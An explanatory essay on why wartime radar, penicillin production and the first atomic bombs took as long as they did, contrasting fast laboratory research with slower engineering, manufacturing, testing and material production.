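Before 1940, nobody could build a useful microwave radar because no device produced enough power at short wavelengths. In February 1940, two British physicists invented one that did. American researchers had it working in a radar by January 1941, but many of the sets they developed from it took another two or three years to reach troops in quantity. Most of that time went into engineering, manufacture and testing.

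### Why short wavelengths needed a new device

A radar set sends out pulses of radio waves and picks up the echoes from an aircraft or ship. The delay before the echo returns gives the distance, and the direction of the antenna gives the bearing. The beam spreads as it travels, so the bearing is never exact. How far it spreads depends on the wavelength and the width of the antenna:

beam width ≈ 70° × wavelength / antenna width

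At a wavelength of 10 centimeters, an antenna 1.8 meters wide gives a beam of about 4 degrees. The US Army's existing gun-laying radar, the SCR-268, worked at about 1.5 meters, where an equally narrow beam would require an antenna 27 meters wide. The SCR-268 used a smaller antenna with a wider beam, but it was still so bulky that, according to Military Wiki, its size was the main complaint about it.

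A narrow beam also shows more detail. Ten miles away, a 4-degree beam is about 0.7 miles wide, and two aircraft flying side by side within that width return a single echo. At a wavelength of 3 centimeters, the same antenna could distinguish aircraft as little as 0.2 miles apart.

British, German and American researchers understood these advantages in the 1930s, but they couldn't generate enough microwave power. The pulse spreads out on its way to the target and the echo spreads out on its way back, so doubling the range takes sixteen times the power. Ordinary vacuum tubes couldn't supply it because a 10-centimeter wave completes three billion cycles a second, and electrons took too long to cross the tube. A smaller tube shortened the trip but overheated at high power. The best American alternative, the klystron, produced about one watt.

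A US Army laboratory concentrated on microwaves in the 1930s, but its equipment could detect ships only within about 3,000 feet. By 1936 its researchers had reached a dead end and turned to the Navy's methods, which used longer waves. In the summer of 1940, an NDRC committee that included people from Bell Labs, General Electric and other large firms surveyed the field and met the same obstacle.

The British Admiralty had set up a committee to investigate radar at ten centimeters. According to AirVectors, a military history website, the work on a receiver went to Oxford, while a team of physicists at Birmingham worked on another part of the problem. Two of the Birmingham physicists, John Randall and Harry Boot, built the cavity magnetron in February 1940. It is a copper block with several hollow chambers around a central space. A magnet bends the paths of the electrons so that they sweep past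 the chambers' openings and set up oscillations inside, much as blowing across a bottle produces a note. The size of the chambers sets the wavelength, and the solid copper carries away the heat.

The magnetron produced kilowatts of power, about a thousand times as much as the klystron. Other things being equal, that multiplies a radar's range by 5.6. The Admiralty had been looking for such a device, so the invention was no accident, but we can't tell from one case whether more teams would have found it sooner.

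### From the magnetron to a working set

| Date | Event | Months since the invention |
|---|---|---|
| February 1940 | Randall and Boot build the cavity magnetron | 0 |
| August 1940 | British researchers track aircraft with it | 6 |
| September 1940 | The Tizard Mission shows it to the Americans | 7 |
| November 1940 | Research begins at MIT | 9 |
| January 1941 | First American set works on a rooftop | 11 |
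| March 1941 | First American test flight | 13 |
| November 1942 | MIT's first ground sets see combat | 33 |
| February 1944 | The SCR-584 sees combat | 48 |

The Tizard Mission, a British delegation led by the scientific adviser Henry Tizard, brought military secrets to Washington to exchange for American ones. The US Army and Navy each expected to learn little about radar from it. On 19 September the British showed the magnetron to the NDRC's microwave committee, and Bell Labs then measured its output at about 15 kilowatts. Five weeks after the demonstration, the NDRC approved a contract for a new laboratory at MIT.

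The founders of the radar laboratory at MIT called it the Radiation Laboratory to suggest nuclear physics and hide its purpose. Gross and Sampat give four reasons for choosing MIT: it had a few scientists with microwave experience, could attract more, was close to the sea, and was close to an airport. The staff divided the radar research among seven groups, which covered areas such as antennas, receivers and transmitter tubes, and an eighth group fitted the parts together. This division let the groups work at the same time.

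On 4 January 1941, about 30 physicists, few of whom had worked on radar before, switched on their first set and within minutes picked up echoes from the Boston skyline. The set used separate antennas for sending and receiving, which would not fit in an aircraft. To use one antenna for both, they needed a switch that would protect the receiver from the outgoing pulse and then let in the echo a few microseconds later. They had one working on 10 January. On 10 March their laboratory flew its first radar in a bomber, four months after research began.

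Getting a radar into combat took much longer. The laboratory's first ground sets used in combat, which a model shop had built by hand, landed in North Africa in November 1942. Part of the delay was because the United States was at peace until Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Before then, the laboratory's director, Lee DuBridge, half expected the laboratory to close in 1942, and the Army had less reason to rush sets into factory production.

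### The SCR-584 from design to combat

The SCR-584 was a radar for aiming anti-aircraft guns. Its history shows how the time divided between research and everything after it.

| Stage | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and first prototype | November 1940 | May 1941 | 7 months |
| Building a set that fits on a truck | May 1941 | November 1941 | 6 months |
| Army trials | November 1941 | April 1942 | 4 months |
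| From order to first delivery | April 1942 | May 1943 | 13 months |
| From first delivery to combat | May 1943 | February 1944 | 9 months |

To make the radar follow an aircraft without a human operator, the designers made the beam circle around the direction in which the antenna pointed. If the aircraft was exactly in the center, the echo stayed equally strong. If it was off to one side, the echo grew stronger each time the beam passed that side, and motors turned the antenna until the difference disappeared. This let the production radar measure direction to within about 0.06 degrees, although its beam was about 4 degrees wide. The prototype first tracked an aircraft automatically on 31 May 1941.

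The team then built a version that fitted on a truck, at first only for further experiments. Army officers tested it at Fort Monroe, Virginia, in February 1942. In more than sixty tracking runs, its probable error was less than 0.06 degrees in angle and about 20 yards in distance. Bell Labs had meanwhile developed an electronic computer to calculate where to aim the guns. On 1 April the developers demonstrated the complete system, and the next day the Army ordered more than 1,200 radars.

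An Army laboratory at Camp Evans, New Jersey, redesigned the prototype to meet military specifications. Its August 1943 report, which a museum on the site has published as InfoAge's *Radio Set SCR-584*, describes the production problems in unusual detail. The Army approved revised requirements only in late December 1942, almost nine months after placing the order. General Electric and Westinghouse had built their first production sets by August 1943, but the Army was still testing the design for approval.

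At General Electric's plant, investigators from the Radiation Laboratory had found that a tube in several receivers produced unwanted oscillations that disturbed the tracking circuit. The Army laboratory's remedy was to add a small resistor and reroute a wire. Correcting the fault took little work once engineers knew the cause, but they could find it only after the factory had built some sets. The Army laboratory also recommended testing one set from each manufacturer every month until November to make sure quality didn't slip.

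The same report includes a plan to run a later version for 5,000 hours at eight hours a day, which would take 625 days. The Army used the SCR-584 at Anzio, Italy, in February 1944 without waiting for a result, accepting some risk of failure to save time.

Many sets reached England that summer, when Germany was launching V-1 flying bombs at London. The sets, together with shells that exploded near their targets, helped gunners on the coast raise their success rate against the bombs from 17 percent in the first week to 74 percent in the last week of August. Factories eventually made nearly 1,700 sets by most counts, although InfoAge gives more than 2,000.

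The whole process took 39 months. If the designers had produced their first prototype instantly, it would have taken 32 months, a speed-up of only 1.2 times. If production and delivery had taken no time, it would have taken 17 months, a speed-up of 2.3 times. But the last two stages involved a good deal of cognitive labor as well as factory work, including the redesign, the revised requirements and the search for faults, so more or better engineering might have shortened them too.

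Preparing factories while development continued might also have saved time. The Army could have started in the summer of 1941, as soon as automatic tracking worked. It would have risked equipping the factories for the wrong design, but the prototype's main principle survived into the final set. Part of the 39 months was therefore spent waiting for proof.

### Why research moved quickly

Radar prototypes were cheap. The laboratory's first contract was worth $455,000 and paid for work on several systems. To test automatic tracking, the SCR-584 team borrowed a gun turret from General Electric and replaced its guns with a camera. A Harvard geologist flew his own light aircraft around Cambridge as the target. Over the war, the United States spent about $1.35 billion on equipment the laboratory designed, more than ten times the cost of the laboratory itself.

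Tests were also short. An engineer could change a circuit, point the antenna at a building and see at once whether the echo had improved. In two months, a team can try 60 ideas one after another if each test takes a day, but only two if each takes a month, however clever its members are. Rapid testing also turned up uses the designers hadn't planned. On a flight in late March 1941, the laboratory's radar for night fighters picked up surfaced submarines three miles away, and finding submarines later became the laboratory's highest priority.

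Staff growth is a less convincing explanation for the early speed, because about 30 people built the first working set. The laboratory had about 20 scientists in November 1940 and more than 1,000 staff at the end of 1942. Staff numbers peaked in August 1945, at nearly 4,000 according to MIT News. In early 1942, DuBridge estimated that he needed 3,000 people, but he wanted most of the extra staff for work such as engineering, installation and maintenance. Gross and Sampat report that by 1943 the laboratory was also exchanging staff with manufacturers.

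A large staff let the laboratory work on many systems at once, and it developed more than a hundred during the war. A group of only 73 people developed one of the most widely used, the long-range navigation system Loran. Recruitment seems to have increased the number of radars more than it sped up the development of each one.

Having users nearby also helped. The Army and Navy kept offices at the laboratory, and by early 1945 about fifty officers visited every day. They could point out that a set was too heavy or too hard to operate before a factory started making it. But DuBridge recalled that his staff often had to work hard to persuade the services that they needed a new radar.

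### What stayed slow

Engineers often had to redesign a laboratory prototype before a factory could make it reliably. At a wavelength of ten centimeters, a wire a few centimeters long is a large fraction of the wavelength, so a small change in its length or position can alter how a circuit behaves. Two radar sets that looked identical could therefore perform differently.

Component suppliers had the same difficulty. Few firms had made microwave parts before the war, so the laboratory had to teach new ones. A maker of car locks learned to make parts for waveguides, the metal pipes that carry microwaves, and a car manufacturer built precision mounts for antennas.

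Small hand-built runs seem to have brought some equipment to the front sooner. Ten days after Pearl Harbor, the Army ordered fifty SCR-582 surveillance radars from the laboratory's model shop. Five of them landed in North Africa eleven months after the order. The SCR-584 took twenty-two months from order to combat, although the two radars differed too much for an exact comparison.

In the summer of 1943, General Electric received an order for 100 sets of a long-range warning radar called Microwave Early Warning, but it didn't expect to deliver any before early 1945. The laboratory built five by hand, and the first reached the English coast in January 1944. Those five were the only sets available for use during the war.

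A radar could still go unused after it was delivered. One of the five sets went to the Pacific island of Saipan, where it sat in crates for months because commanders thought their existing defenses were adequate. On the night of 27 November 1944, Japanese aircraft slipped past the older radars. Admiral Chester Nimitz gave the new set the highest priority on 3 December, but crews first had to clear a road up a mountain and blast off its peak to make a site. The radar became fully operational a month later, after the last Japanese bomb had fallen on the island. The month of installation was hard to avoid, but the earlier delay was a failure of command that more research would not have shortened.

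Experience made later projects faster. In February 1944 the Navy asked for an airborne radar that could detect low-flying aircraft beyond the horizon and relay the picture to a ship. The first production system arrived thirteen months later, whereas the SCR-584 had taken thirty months from the start of research to first delivery. By then the laboratory had suitable components and many more engineers, and at the peak it devoted about a fifth of its technical staff time to the project. Some preliminary work had begun before the Navy's request, so the full development time was longer than thirteen months.

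### The radar that water vapor weakened

The laboratory's 3-centimeter radar for bombing through cloud showed the ground more sharply than the British 10-centimeter version. Engineers went on to develop radar at an even shorter wavelength, 1.25 centimeters, where an antenna of a given size produces a beam one-eighth as wide as at 10. But the 1.25-centimeter radar lost range in humid air, because water vapor absorbs waves of that length.

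Water vapor absorbs most strongly near 22 gigahertz, according to the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Atmospheric Radar Wave Absorption*. That frequency corresponds to a wavelength of about 1.36 centimeters, very close to the one the engineers had chosen. Even weak absorption greatly reduces a radar signal over a long distance. Suppose humid air removes 5 percent of the remaining power in each kilometer. The wave travels 100 kilometers to reach a target 50 kilometers away and return, so only 0.95^100, or 0.6 percent, of the power that would otherwise return is left. Making up the loss would take about 170 times the transmitter power.

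Nobody had measured this absorption well enough beforehand. Menon (1964), in *Atmospheric Absorption in the Range of Wavelength*, credits the basic theory of how atmospheric gases absorb microwaves to the physicist John Van Vleck and dates it to near the end of the war. Measuring the absorption earlier would also have been difficult, because few laboratories had a good source of 1.25-centimeter waves.

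An earlier measurement of how strongly humid air absorbs microwaves could have led the engineers to choose another wavelength, but more money could not have made the air transparent at the one they chose. The mistake harmed the radar program less than it might have, because sets at 10 and 3 centimeters already handled most radar tasks. After the war, radar engineers largely moved to wavelengths on either side of the absorption peak.

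## How did penicillin reach mass production, and why did its synthesis fail?

Penicillin reached mass production because researchers found molds that made far more of it and engineers learned to grow them in large sterile tanks. Over the same years, about a thousand chemists tried to make the drug without the mold but failed, mainly because nobody yet knew a reaction gentle enough to build the molecule.

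### The ten years after Fleming

In September 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist in London, noticed that a mold had killed the bacteria around it on a glass dish. He grew the mold in broth and found that the broth killed many dangerous bacteria but did not harm rabbits. He didn't try it on infected animals (Short 2021, *Antibacterial Warfare*), so he had little evidence that it could cure anyone.

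*Patents in the Antibiotic Industry* (Costello, 1966) describes three technical problems that Fleming could not solve. The mold made very little penicillin, he could not extract it from the broth, and the broth lost its strength so unpredictably that he could not compare one test with another. Harold Raistrick, a London biochemist, also tried to purify penicillin and failed. In 1940 Fleming wrote that "the trouble of making it seemed not worthwhile". Meanwhile, doctors had begun using sulfa drugs, and interest in other ways of killing bacteria declined.

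A team at Oxford led by Howard Florey, a pathologist, and Ernst Chain, a biochemist, solved the second and third problems between 1939 and 1941. Their colleague Norman Heatley moved the penicillin from the broth into a solvent and then back into clean water, which left many of the impurities behind. He also found a reliable way to measure the penicillin's strength by putting samples on a plate of bacteria and seeing how large an area each one cleared.

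In May 1940 the team showed that penicillin protected mice from a deadly infection. The first patient, a policeman named Albert Alexander, received it on 12 February 1941 and improved within days, but he died after the supply ran out.

Costello estimates that turning Fleming's discovery into a working drug cost only about $75,000. A modest grant to the right team might therefore have saved several years, although Raistrick's failure suggests that not every able chemist would have succeeded. The Oxford team was lucky that it didn't test penicillin on guinea pigs first, since they react badly to it and the result might have ended the project.

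### Getting more penicillin from the mold

The Oxford team's yield was still too low. In an oral history quoted by UW–Madison, Kenneth Raper, who worked on the molds in the United States, recalled that the British had been getting about four units of penicillin per milliliter of broth. At that yield, a patient who needed a million units would require 250 liters of broth, even if purification wasted nothing.

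Florey and Heatley took the problem to a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, which specialized in fermentation. They arrived on 14 July 1941, and work began the next day, according to USDA's *Penicillin opening the era of antibiotics*.

The first large gain came from changing the mold's food. The Peoria laboratory had been looking for uses for corn-steep liquor, the liquid left over when manufacturers soak corn to make starch. It is rich in nutrients and contains substances that the mold can build into penicillin. Andrew Moyer, the laboratory's expert on feeding molds, added it to the broth, and the yield rose about tenfold. He also replaced ordinary sugar with lactose, which the mold digests slowly, so it makes penicillin for longer. By Christmas, Raper recalled, the laboratory was getting about 40 units per milliliter.

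The next step was to grow the mold throughout the broth instead of only on top. The mold needs air, so in a still vessel it forms a thin layer on the surface, and a deeper vessel produces almost no more penicillin. Factories that grew it this way had to fill, inoculate and empty thousands of flasks. Stirring the broth and pumping air through it lets the mold grow at every depth, so output depends on the volume of the tank. A 10,000-gallon tank holds about as much as 38,000 one-liter flasks.

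Fleming's mold made only traces of penicillin when submerged, so Raper's group had to look for another mold that would grow well in a tank. During the war, Time's *Penicillin Production* reported that tanks had cut the shortest growing cycle from six days to three and helped reduce the price by nearly 85 percent.

The Peoria laboratory then searched for a more productive mold in soil from around the world, spoiled food and other samples. Nearly all the *Penicillium* molds it tested made some penicillin, but very few made nearly as much as the best strains already in use, according to *Structural Variation among Wild and Industrial Strains of Penicillium chrysogenum*. In 1943 the staff found the most productive mold on a cantaloupe from a local market. *Genomic mutational analysis of the impact of the classical strain improvement program* reports that a natural variant of this mold made almost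 three times as much penicillin as the first strain manufacturers used in tanks.

Researchers improved the cantaloupe mold further by damaging its genes at random. They exposed spores to radiation, grew the survivors and measured how much penicillin each one made. Most changes were useless or harmful, but a few raised the yield, and researchers didn't need to know why. The Carnegie Institution produced a better mutant with X-rays, and the University of Wisconsin then improved that mutant with ultraviolet light. Many laboratories could test mutants at the same time, but the ultraviolet work could not start until Carnegie had found the X-ray mutant.

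The table gives approximate yields. Those for the last three strains are the figures usually quoted for them, and factories often got less.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Corn-steep liquor and lactose | 4 units per milliliter | 40 units per milliliter |
| Growth in deep tanks | Traces, with Fleming's mold | Usable yields, with a new strain |
| Best natural variant of the cantaloupe mold | About 80 units per milliliter | About 250 units per milliliter |
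| X-ray mutant | About 250 units per milliliter | About 500 units per milliliter |
| Ultraviolet mutant | About 500 units per milliliter | About 900 units per milliliter |

Costello reports an even larger improvement, from about 210 liters of broth per million units in the early years to half a liter by 1945. The first figure agrees well with Raper's, but the second implies a yield of 2,000 units per milliliter, which is about twice what the best mutant gave and probably too high for that date.

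### Better molds or more tanks?

American penicillin output grew enormously in two years. These totals come from the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*, and the number of patients is calculated at a million units each.

| Year | US output (billion units) | Enough for | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 | 21,000 patients | |
| 1944 | 1,663 | 1.7 million patients | 79 times |
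| 1945 | more than 6,800 | 6.8 million patients | about 4 times |

Other sources disagree on some of these numbers. Mailer and Mason, in *Penicillin*, give nearly 8,000 billion units for 1945. Gross and Sampat's figure of 425 million units for December 1943 looks too low. If the year's total was 21 billion, the monthly average was 1.75 billion, and December should have been above that. The 425 million is probably from earlier in the year, so output grew less steeply in the six months after December than their figures suggest.

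Output depends on how much broth the factories ferment, how much penicillin each liter contains and how much of it survives purification. Nobody seems to have published a full record of all three, but we can use the known yields to estimate roughly how much each contributed.

Production engineering contributed more than better molds to the increase in penicillin output between 1943 and 1944. The cantaloupe mold could have multiplied output by about three if every factory had switched to it. *The Discovery of Penicillin* puts its advantage over Fleming's original strain at six times. Even the higher figure leaves a factor of 13 in the increase, which must have come from more and larger tanks, shorter growing cycles, fewer spoiled batches and better purification.

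Yield gains and other factors contributed more evenly to the fourfold growth in production between 1944 and 1945. If all producers had moved from the natural variant to the X-ray mutant, their yield would have doubled, which would account for about one of the two doublings in production. This estimate overstates the mutant's contribution, because some factories surely changed strains late or not at all.

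The tanks would still have been of little use without the earlier gains in yield. At Oxford's four units per milliliter, producing the 1945 output would have required 1.7 billion liters of broth, or about 45,000 fillings of a 10,000-gallon tank. At 500 units per milliliter, it would have required about 360 fillings. These figures don't account for losses in purification.

### What held up production at each stage

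| Period | Main limit on supply | What relaxed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 to 1939 | No way to extract penicillin or measure it reliably | Oxford's methods |
| 1940 to 1941 | Yield | Corn-steep liquor and lactose |
| 1942 to early 1943 | Growing the mold in tanks without contamination | New strains and engineering |
| Mid-1943 to early 1944 | Too few factories | Construction with priority access to materials |

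The laboratory in Peoria raised the yield tenfold in five months. Another 26 months passed before Pfizer, a chemical company, opened the first commercial plant for growing the mold in deep tanks, on 1 March 1944. As with radar, most of the time went into the work that came after the early laboratory success.

Much of the engineering difficulty came from keeping the tanks sterile. Some bacteria make an enzyme that destroys penicillin, and a few of them can ruin a whole batch. In a factory with 38,000 flasks, losing one to contamination hardly matters, but one leaking valve can spoil all the penicillin in a single tank of the same total volume. Engineers therefore also had to sterilize the air they pumped through the broth.

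That air also made the corn-steep liquor foam badly, until the drug company Squibb found an additive that stopped it. The growing mold gave off heat, so the tanks needed new cooling systems. Manufacturers then had to purify a drug that heat destroyed, and they could lose up to two-thirds of it at this stage. A factory that cut its losses from two-thirds to one-third would have doubled its output without growing more mold.

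Pfizer had a head start because it had been growing another mold since 1919 to make citric acid for food and soft drinks, as *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* describes. The wartime program therefore didn't have to invent industrial fermentation. Without that experience, the work would probably have taken longer than 26 months.

The shortage of penicillin also slowed the collection of medical evidence. The first patient treated with American penicillin, in March 1942, used half the country's supply. There was enough for ten more patients by June and for about a hundred by the end of the year. After a nightclub fire in Boston that November, doctors gave 13 burn patients such small doses that they could not tell whether the drug had helped.

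Production was delayed because companies wanted more proof before they built factories, and doctors couldn't supply much proof without more penicillin. Trials on about 400 wounded soldiers at two Army hospitals in 1943 convinced the Army that it needed large amounts of the drug. The War Production Board, which controlled industrial materials, took charge of expanding production that year and chose about 20 firms from the 175 it considered.

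Even then, factories took time to build. BusinessWeek's *Push for Penicillin* (September 1943) reported that the country could treat only a few hundred cases a week and that new plants had just received top priority for materials. Private companies paid nearly three-quarters of the plants' $30 million cost. The government might have saved some months by paying for tanks in early 1942, but it would have had to order them before anyone had a good strain or knew how to keep the tanks sterile.

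The German effort suggests how much the American program gained from its scale. Hoechst began work on penicillin in 1942, but by June 1944, Short writes, it could make only enough to dust on shallow wounds.

### A thousand chemists and no synthetic drug

In 1941 many chemists expected synthesis to make the mold obsolete. They had recently learned to synthesize several vitamins, and synthetic vitamins from the drug company Merck had replaced natural extracts. Fermentation, by contrast, was expensive and gave an impure product. As late as April 1944, a pound of pure penicillin cost about $45,000 to make.

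John Sheehan, who worked at Merck during the war, estimated that at least 1,000 chemists tried to synthesize penicillin (Swann 1983, *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II*). Time's *Penicillin Synthesis* gives the same number and reports that they worked in 39 American and British laboratories and spent about $20 million. That is two-thirds of what the American penicillin plants cost.

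Before chemists could synthesize penicillin, they had to know how its atoms were joined, and working this out took most of the war. They had very little pure penicillin to study. Early publications had also wrongly claimed that it contained no sulfur, and the Oxford chemists left sulfur out of their formula even though one of their own tests had indicated it. Chemists at Squibb made the same error before sulfur was identified in 1943.

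British and American samples then turned out to be two different forms of penicillin, with the same core but different side chains. Late in 1943 Chain and his Oxford colleague Edward Abraham proposed that the core contained a beta-lactam, a ring of three carbon atoms and one nitrogen atom. Chemists at Merck could not confirm the proposal, and others favored a different structure. Dorothy Hodgkin at Oxford settled the question in 1945 by passing X-rays through penicillin crystals and working out the atoms' positions from how the rays scattered.

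Once chemists knew penicillin's structure, they could see why it was so hard to synthesize. Atoms in a four-sided ring have to bond at angles of about 90 degrees, much tighter than normal, so the ring is strained and breaks open easily. The usual ways of closing such a ring required heat or harsh chemicals, which would also destroy it. Sheehan compared using them to "placing an anvil on top of a house of cards", according to the University of Michigan's *UM Does Big Things*.

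In January 1944 Merck reported that a reaction between two simpler compounds had produced a trace of something that killed bacteria, and an Oxford group got a similar result two months later. The reaction did make penicillin, but far too little to be useful, and Vincent du Vigneaud's team at Cornell didn't isolate crystals of the synthetic drug until 1946. The American government had already ended its support for the work in December 1945, because no practical process existed and the mold was supplying all the penicillin anyone needed.

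Sheehan took up the problem again at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1948, when most other chemists thought it too difficult or no longer worth solving. He decided he needed a new reaction, and his group developed one that closed the ring in water at room temperature. In 1957, after nine years, he announced the first planned synthesis of a penicillin. Even if ten people had worked with him the whole time, the work would have taken about 90 person-years, far less than the wartime program used.

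The synthesis never replaced fermentation. Manufacturers still grow the mold to make 50,000 to 60,000 tonnes of penicillin a year, according to *Penicillium chrysogenum, a Vintage Model with a Cutting-Edge Profile in Biotechnology*. Sheehan's work and the wartime research were more useful for modifying natural penicillin to make new drugs.

The synthesis program may also have delayed the natural drug. Companies hesitated to spend millions on tanks that a chemical process might soon make worthless. Costello suggests that they also preferred synthesis because it could give them valuable patents, and that this explains why large supplies came two and a half years after they learned of the Peoria methods. This explanation is too strong, because Swann found that Merck still had doubts about committing to synthesis in the autumn of 1942, and the difficulties with tanks and purification were real.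 Competition between the two programs probably caused some delay, but nobody has measured it.

The synthesis program is unusually good evidence on whether labor alone can force a result, because the same countries pursued the same drug by another route at the same time and succeeded. More workers helped the fermentation program because it could improve in small steps. Anyone who found a mold that made 20 percent more penicillin increased the supply, even without understanding the mold's chemistry. In synthesis, a chemist who could build nine-tenths of the molecule still had no drug, and a thousand chemists trying the reactions they already knew were likely to fall short too.

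The test has flaws. The program lasted only a few years, its chemists were short of penicillin to study, and British and American teams did not share everything they learned. Sheehan also began with a structure that the wartime chemists had spent years working out, so comparing person-years overstates his efficiency. With more time, the larger group might have found his reaction too.

The chemists partly lacked cognitive labor, since someone had to think of a gentler way to close the ring. But Sheehan still needed years in the laboratory to find one that worked, and the dispute over the structure ended only when Hodgkin had good crystals to measure. More good ideas might have shortened the search, but chemists would still have had to make and test the compounds.

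## What determined when the first atomic bombs were ready?

For most of the war, the supply of uranium-235 and plutonium determined when the first atomic bombs could be ready. By early May 1945, the scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, had everything for the uranium bomb except the uranium, and they waited until late July for the factories to produce enough. The plutonium bomb is a less clear case. The scientists learned in 1944 that their first design would not work with plutonium, and they had a new one ready at almost the same time as the plutonium.

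### Why the material was hard to get

Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238, and only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the form, or isotope, that a uranium bomb needs. Isotopes of the same element react almost identically, so chemists could not separate them the way they usually separate a mixture, with a reaction that affects one ingredient and not the other. Engineers had to rely on the difference in mass instead. Uranium-235 atoms are only about 1 percent lighter than the rest, so separating them took thousands of repeated steps or enormous machines. Even a perfect plant would have to process about 140 kilograms of natural uranium to collect one kilogram of uranium-235.

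Plutonium and uranium are different elements, so chemists can separate them, but almost no plutonium exists in nature. It forms in a nuclear reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. The uranium came out of the reactor so radioactive that operators had to leave it under water for several weeks, then extract the plutonium by remote control behind thick concrete. A team under the chemist Glenn Seaborg isolated the first weighable sample in August 1942. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), going from such experiments to a production plant meant scaling up about a billion times.

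The Manhattan Project had spent roughly $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, just over 90 percent of it on production. About $1.2 billion went to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the uranium plants were, and $390 million to Hanford, Washington, where the plutonium reactors were. Raw materials made up most of the other production costs. Los Alamos cost about $74 million, or 4 percent of the total.

### A ranking that kept changing

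Of the five methods OSRD was funding in spring 1942, three separated uranium isotopes. Gaseous diffusion pushes a uranium gas through a porous barrier, which the lighter molecules pass through slightly more often. A centrifuge spins the gas so that the heavier molecules move outward. Electromagnetic separation sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of the lighter ones more sharply. The other two methods made plutonium in reactors, one using graphite to slow the neutrons and the other using heavy water. A sixth method, thermal diffusion, relied on the tendency of lighter molecules to collect near a hot wall. The government's uranium committee had looked at it in 1940 and left it to the Navy.

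As Scherer points out, the methods changed rank several times.

| Date | In favor | Out of favor |
|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | Gaseous diffusion, centrifuge | |
| May 1942 | No clear leader | |
| September 1942 | Electromagnetic | |
| November 1942 | Electromagnetic, graphite reactor | Centrifuge (canceled), gaseous diffusion (lower priority) |
| December 1942 | Gaseous diffusion, graphite reactor | Electromagnetic (a small plant only, until a compromise) |
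| Late summer 1943 | Electromagnetic (plant doubled) | Gaseous diffusion (partial enrichment only) |
| Mid-1944 | Thermal diffusion (revived) | Gaseous diffusion |
| Spring 1945 | All three surviving uranium methods, graphite reactor | |

In the autumn of 1942, the scientific committee in charge considered relying entirely on the electromagnetic method, until James Conant dissuaded it. Within weeks, a review led by Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer at MIT, ranked gaseous diffusion first and doubted that the electromagnetic method could ever produce a useful amount of uranium-235. Both groups knew the field and had seen much the same results, so if they had been forced to pick one method, they would have been close to guessing.

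### The material from 1942 to 1945

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1942 | The Army secures about 1,000 tons of uranium ore stored in New York |
| December 1942 | First chain reaction; Roosevelt approves full-scale plants |
| February 1943 | Construction of the electromagnetic plant begins |
| November 1943 | A pilot reactor starts at Oak Ridge |
| February 1944 | The electromagnetic plant has its first samples for Los Alamos |
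| Spring 1944 | The pilot reactor's plutonium reaches Los Alamos |
| September 1944 | The first Hanford reactor starts, then loses power |
| February 1945 | Hanford ships its first plutonium |
| March 1945 | The two diffusion plants are feeding the electromagnetic plant |
| May 1945 | Plutonium output is five times April's |
| July 1945 | First plutonium test; Los Alamos completes the uranium parts for a bomb |

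Uranium ore never held the project up for long, thanks to a Belgian mining executive, Edgar Sengier. In 1940 he sent more than 1,000 tons of rich ore from the Congo to New York. When an Army officer approached him two years later, Sengier immediately offered it. Pure uranium metal was scarcer. Shortages of uranium and graphite delayed Enrico Fermi's experimental reactor in Chicago, which contained 50 tons of uranium oxide and only six tons of metal.

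#### Electromagnetic separation

Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who took command in September 1942, had just overseen the building of the Pentagon. He wanted to skip pilot plants and go straight from the laboratory to full-scale plants. In January 1943 he told the contractors for the electromagnetic plant to have its first unit, an oval of 96 vacuum tanks that the engineers called a racetrack, running by 1 July. Builders broke ground in February, a month before the designers settled the plans. Copper was so scarce that the Treasury lent almost 15,000 tons of silver for the magnets.

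The first racetrack failed its trials that autumn. Tanks leaked, welds broke, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnet coils. Groves shut it down on 15 December and sent the coils back to the manufacturer for cleaning. The second racetrack ran better but broke down constantly. The first four racetracks didn't run together until April 1944, four months late. Better maintenance and chemistry made the plant reliable the following winter.

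A pilot plant would probably have revealed the dirty oil sooner. But the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge took nine months to build, so a pilot racetrack might well have caused a longer delay than the breakdowns did.

#### Gaseous diffusion

The gaseous diffusion plant had a worse problem. For most of 1943 and 1944, nobody could make enough good barrier, which needed microscopic holes of even size and had to withstand a corrosive gas. Construction of the main building, half a mile long, began in September 1943 anyway. By then Groves had cancelled the upper part of the plant, so it would only partly enrich the uranium before passing it on to the racetracks.

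In January 1944 General Leslie Groves switched the gaseous diffusion plant to a new type of barrier, although a factory had already installed equipment to make the old one. Even the British, who had championed gaseous diffusion, gave up on it for a time that year. The new barrier eventually worked. The plant went through leak tests in the winter and was running by March 1945, 27 months after its approval.

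A lack of money didn't cause this delay, since Groves had ordered a crash program on the barrier and paid for the building before there was any barrier to put in it. The researchers had to make each version, test it, and then find out whether a factory could mass-produce it. More researchers could have shortened that search only by trying more versions at once.

#### The Hanford reactors

Groves visited Chicago in October 1942 and gave the reactor designers a week to choose a design, telling them that even a wrong decision was better than none. They chose a helium-cooled reactor. Fermi's measurements then showed that the chain reaction had more margin than anyone had expected, which made a simpler water-cooled reactor possible. The chemical company DuPont adopted the water-cooled design in February 1943. Little was lost by choosing helium first, since nobody had begun to build that reactor.

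At Hanford, DuPont was short of workers and final blueprints. In the summer of 1943 it stopped work on the buildings for extracting plutonium to concentrate on the first reactor. Each piece of uranium fuel needed a sealed aluminum can to keep out the cooling water, and so many cans leaked that officials still feared a fuel shortage in the summer of 1944.

The first full-scale reactor started in late September 1944. Within hours its power began to fall, and by the next evening the chain reaction had stopped. It restarted by itself the following day, then faded again. Physicists worked out within days that the reactor was producing xenon-135, a gas that strongly absorbs neutrons and has a half-life of about nine hours. The gas built up until it stopped the reaction, which could restart once enough of the gas had decayed. The pilot reactor had run at too low a power to make the effect obvious.

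The remedy was to add more uranium, which was possible because DuPont's engineers had given the reactor about a third more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for, despite some complaints about the extra work. Filling those channels produced enough neutrons to overcome the xenon. Without them, DuPont would have had to rebuild the reactor or run it at a fraction of its intended power.

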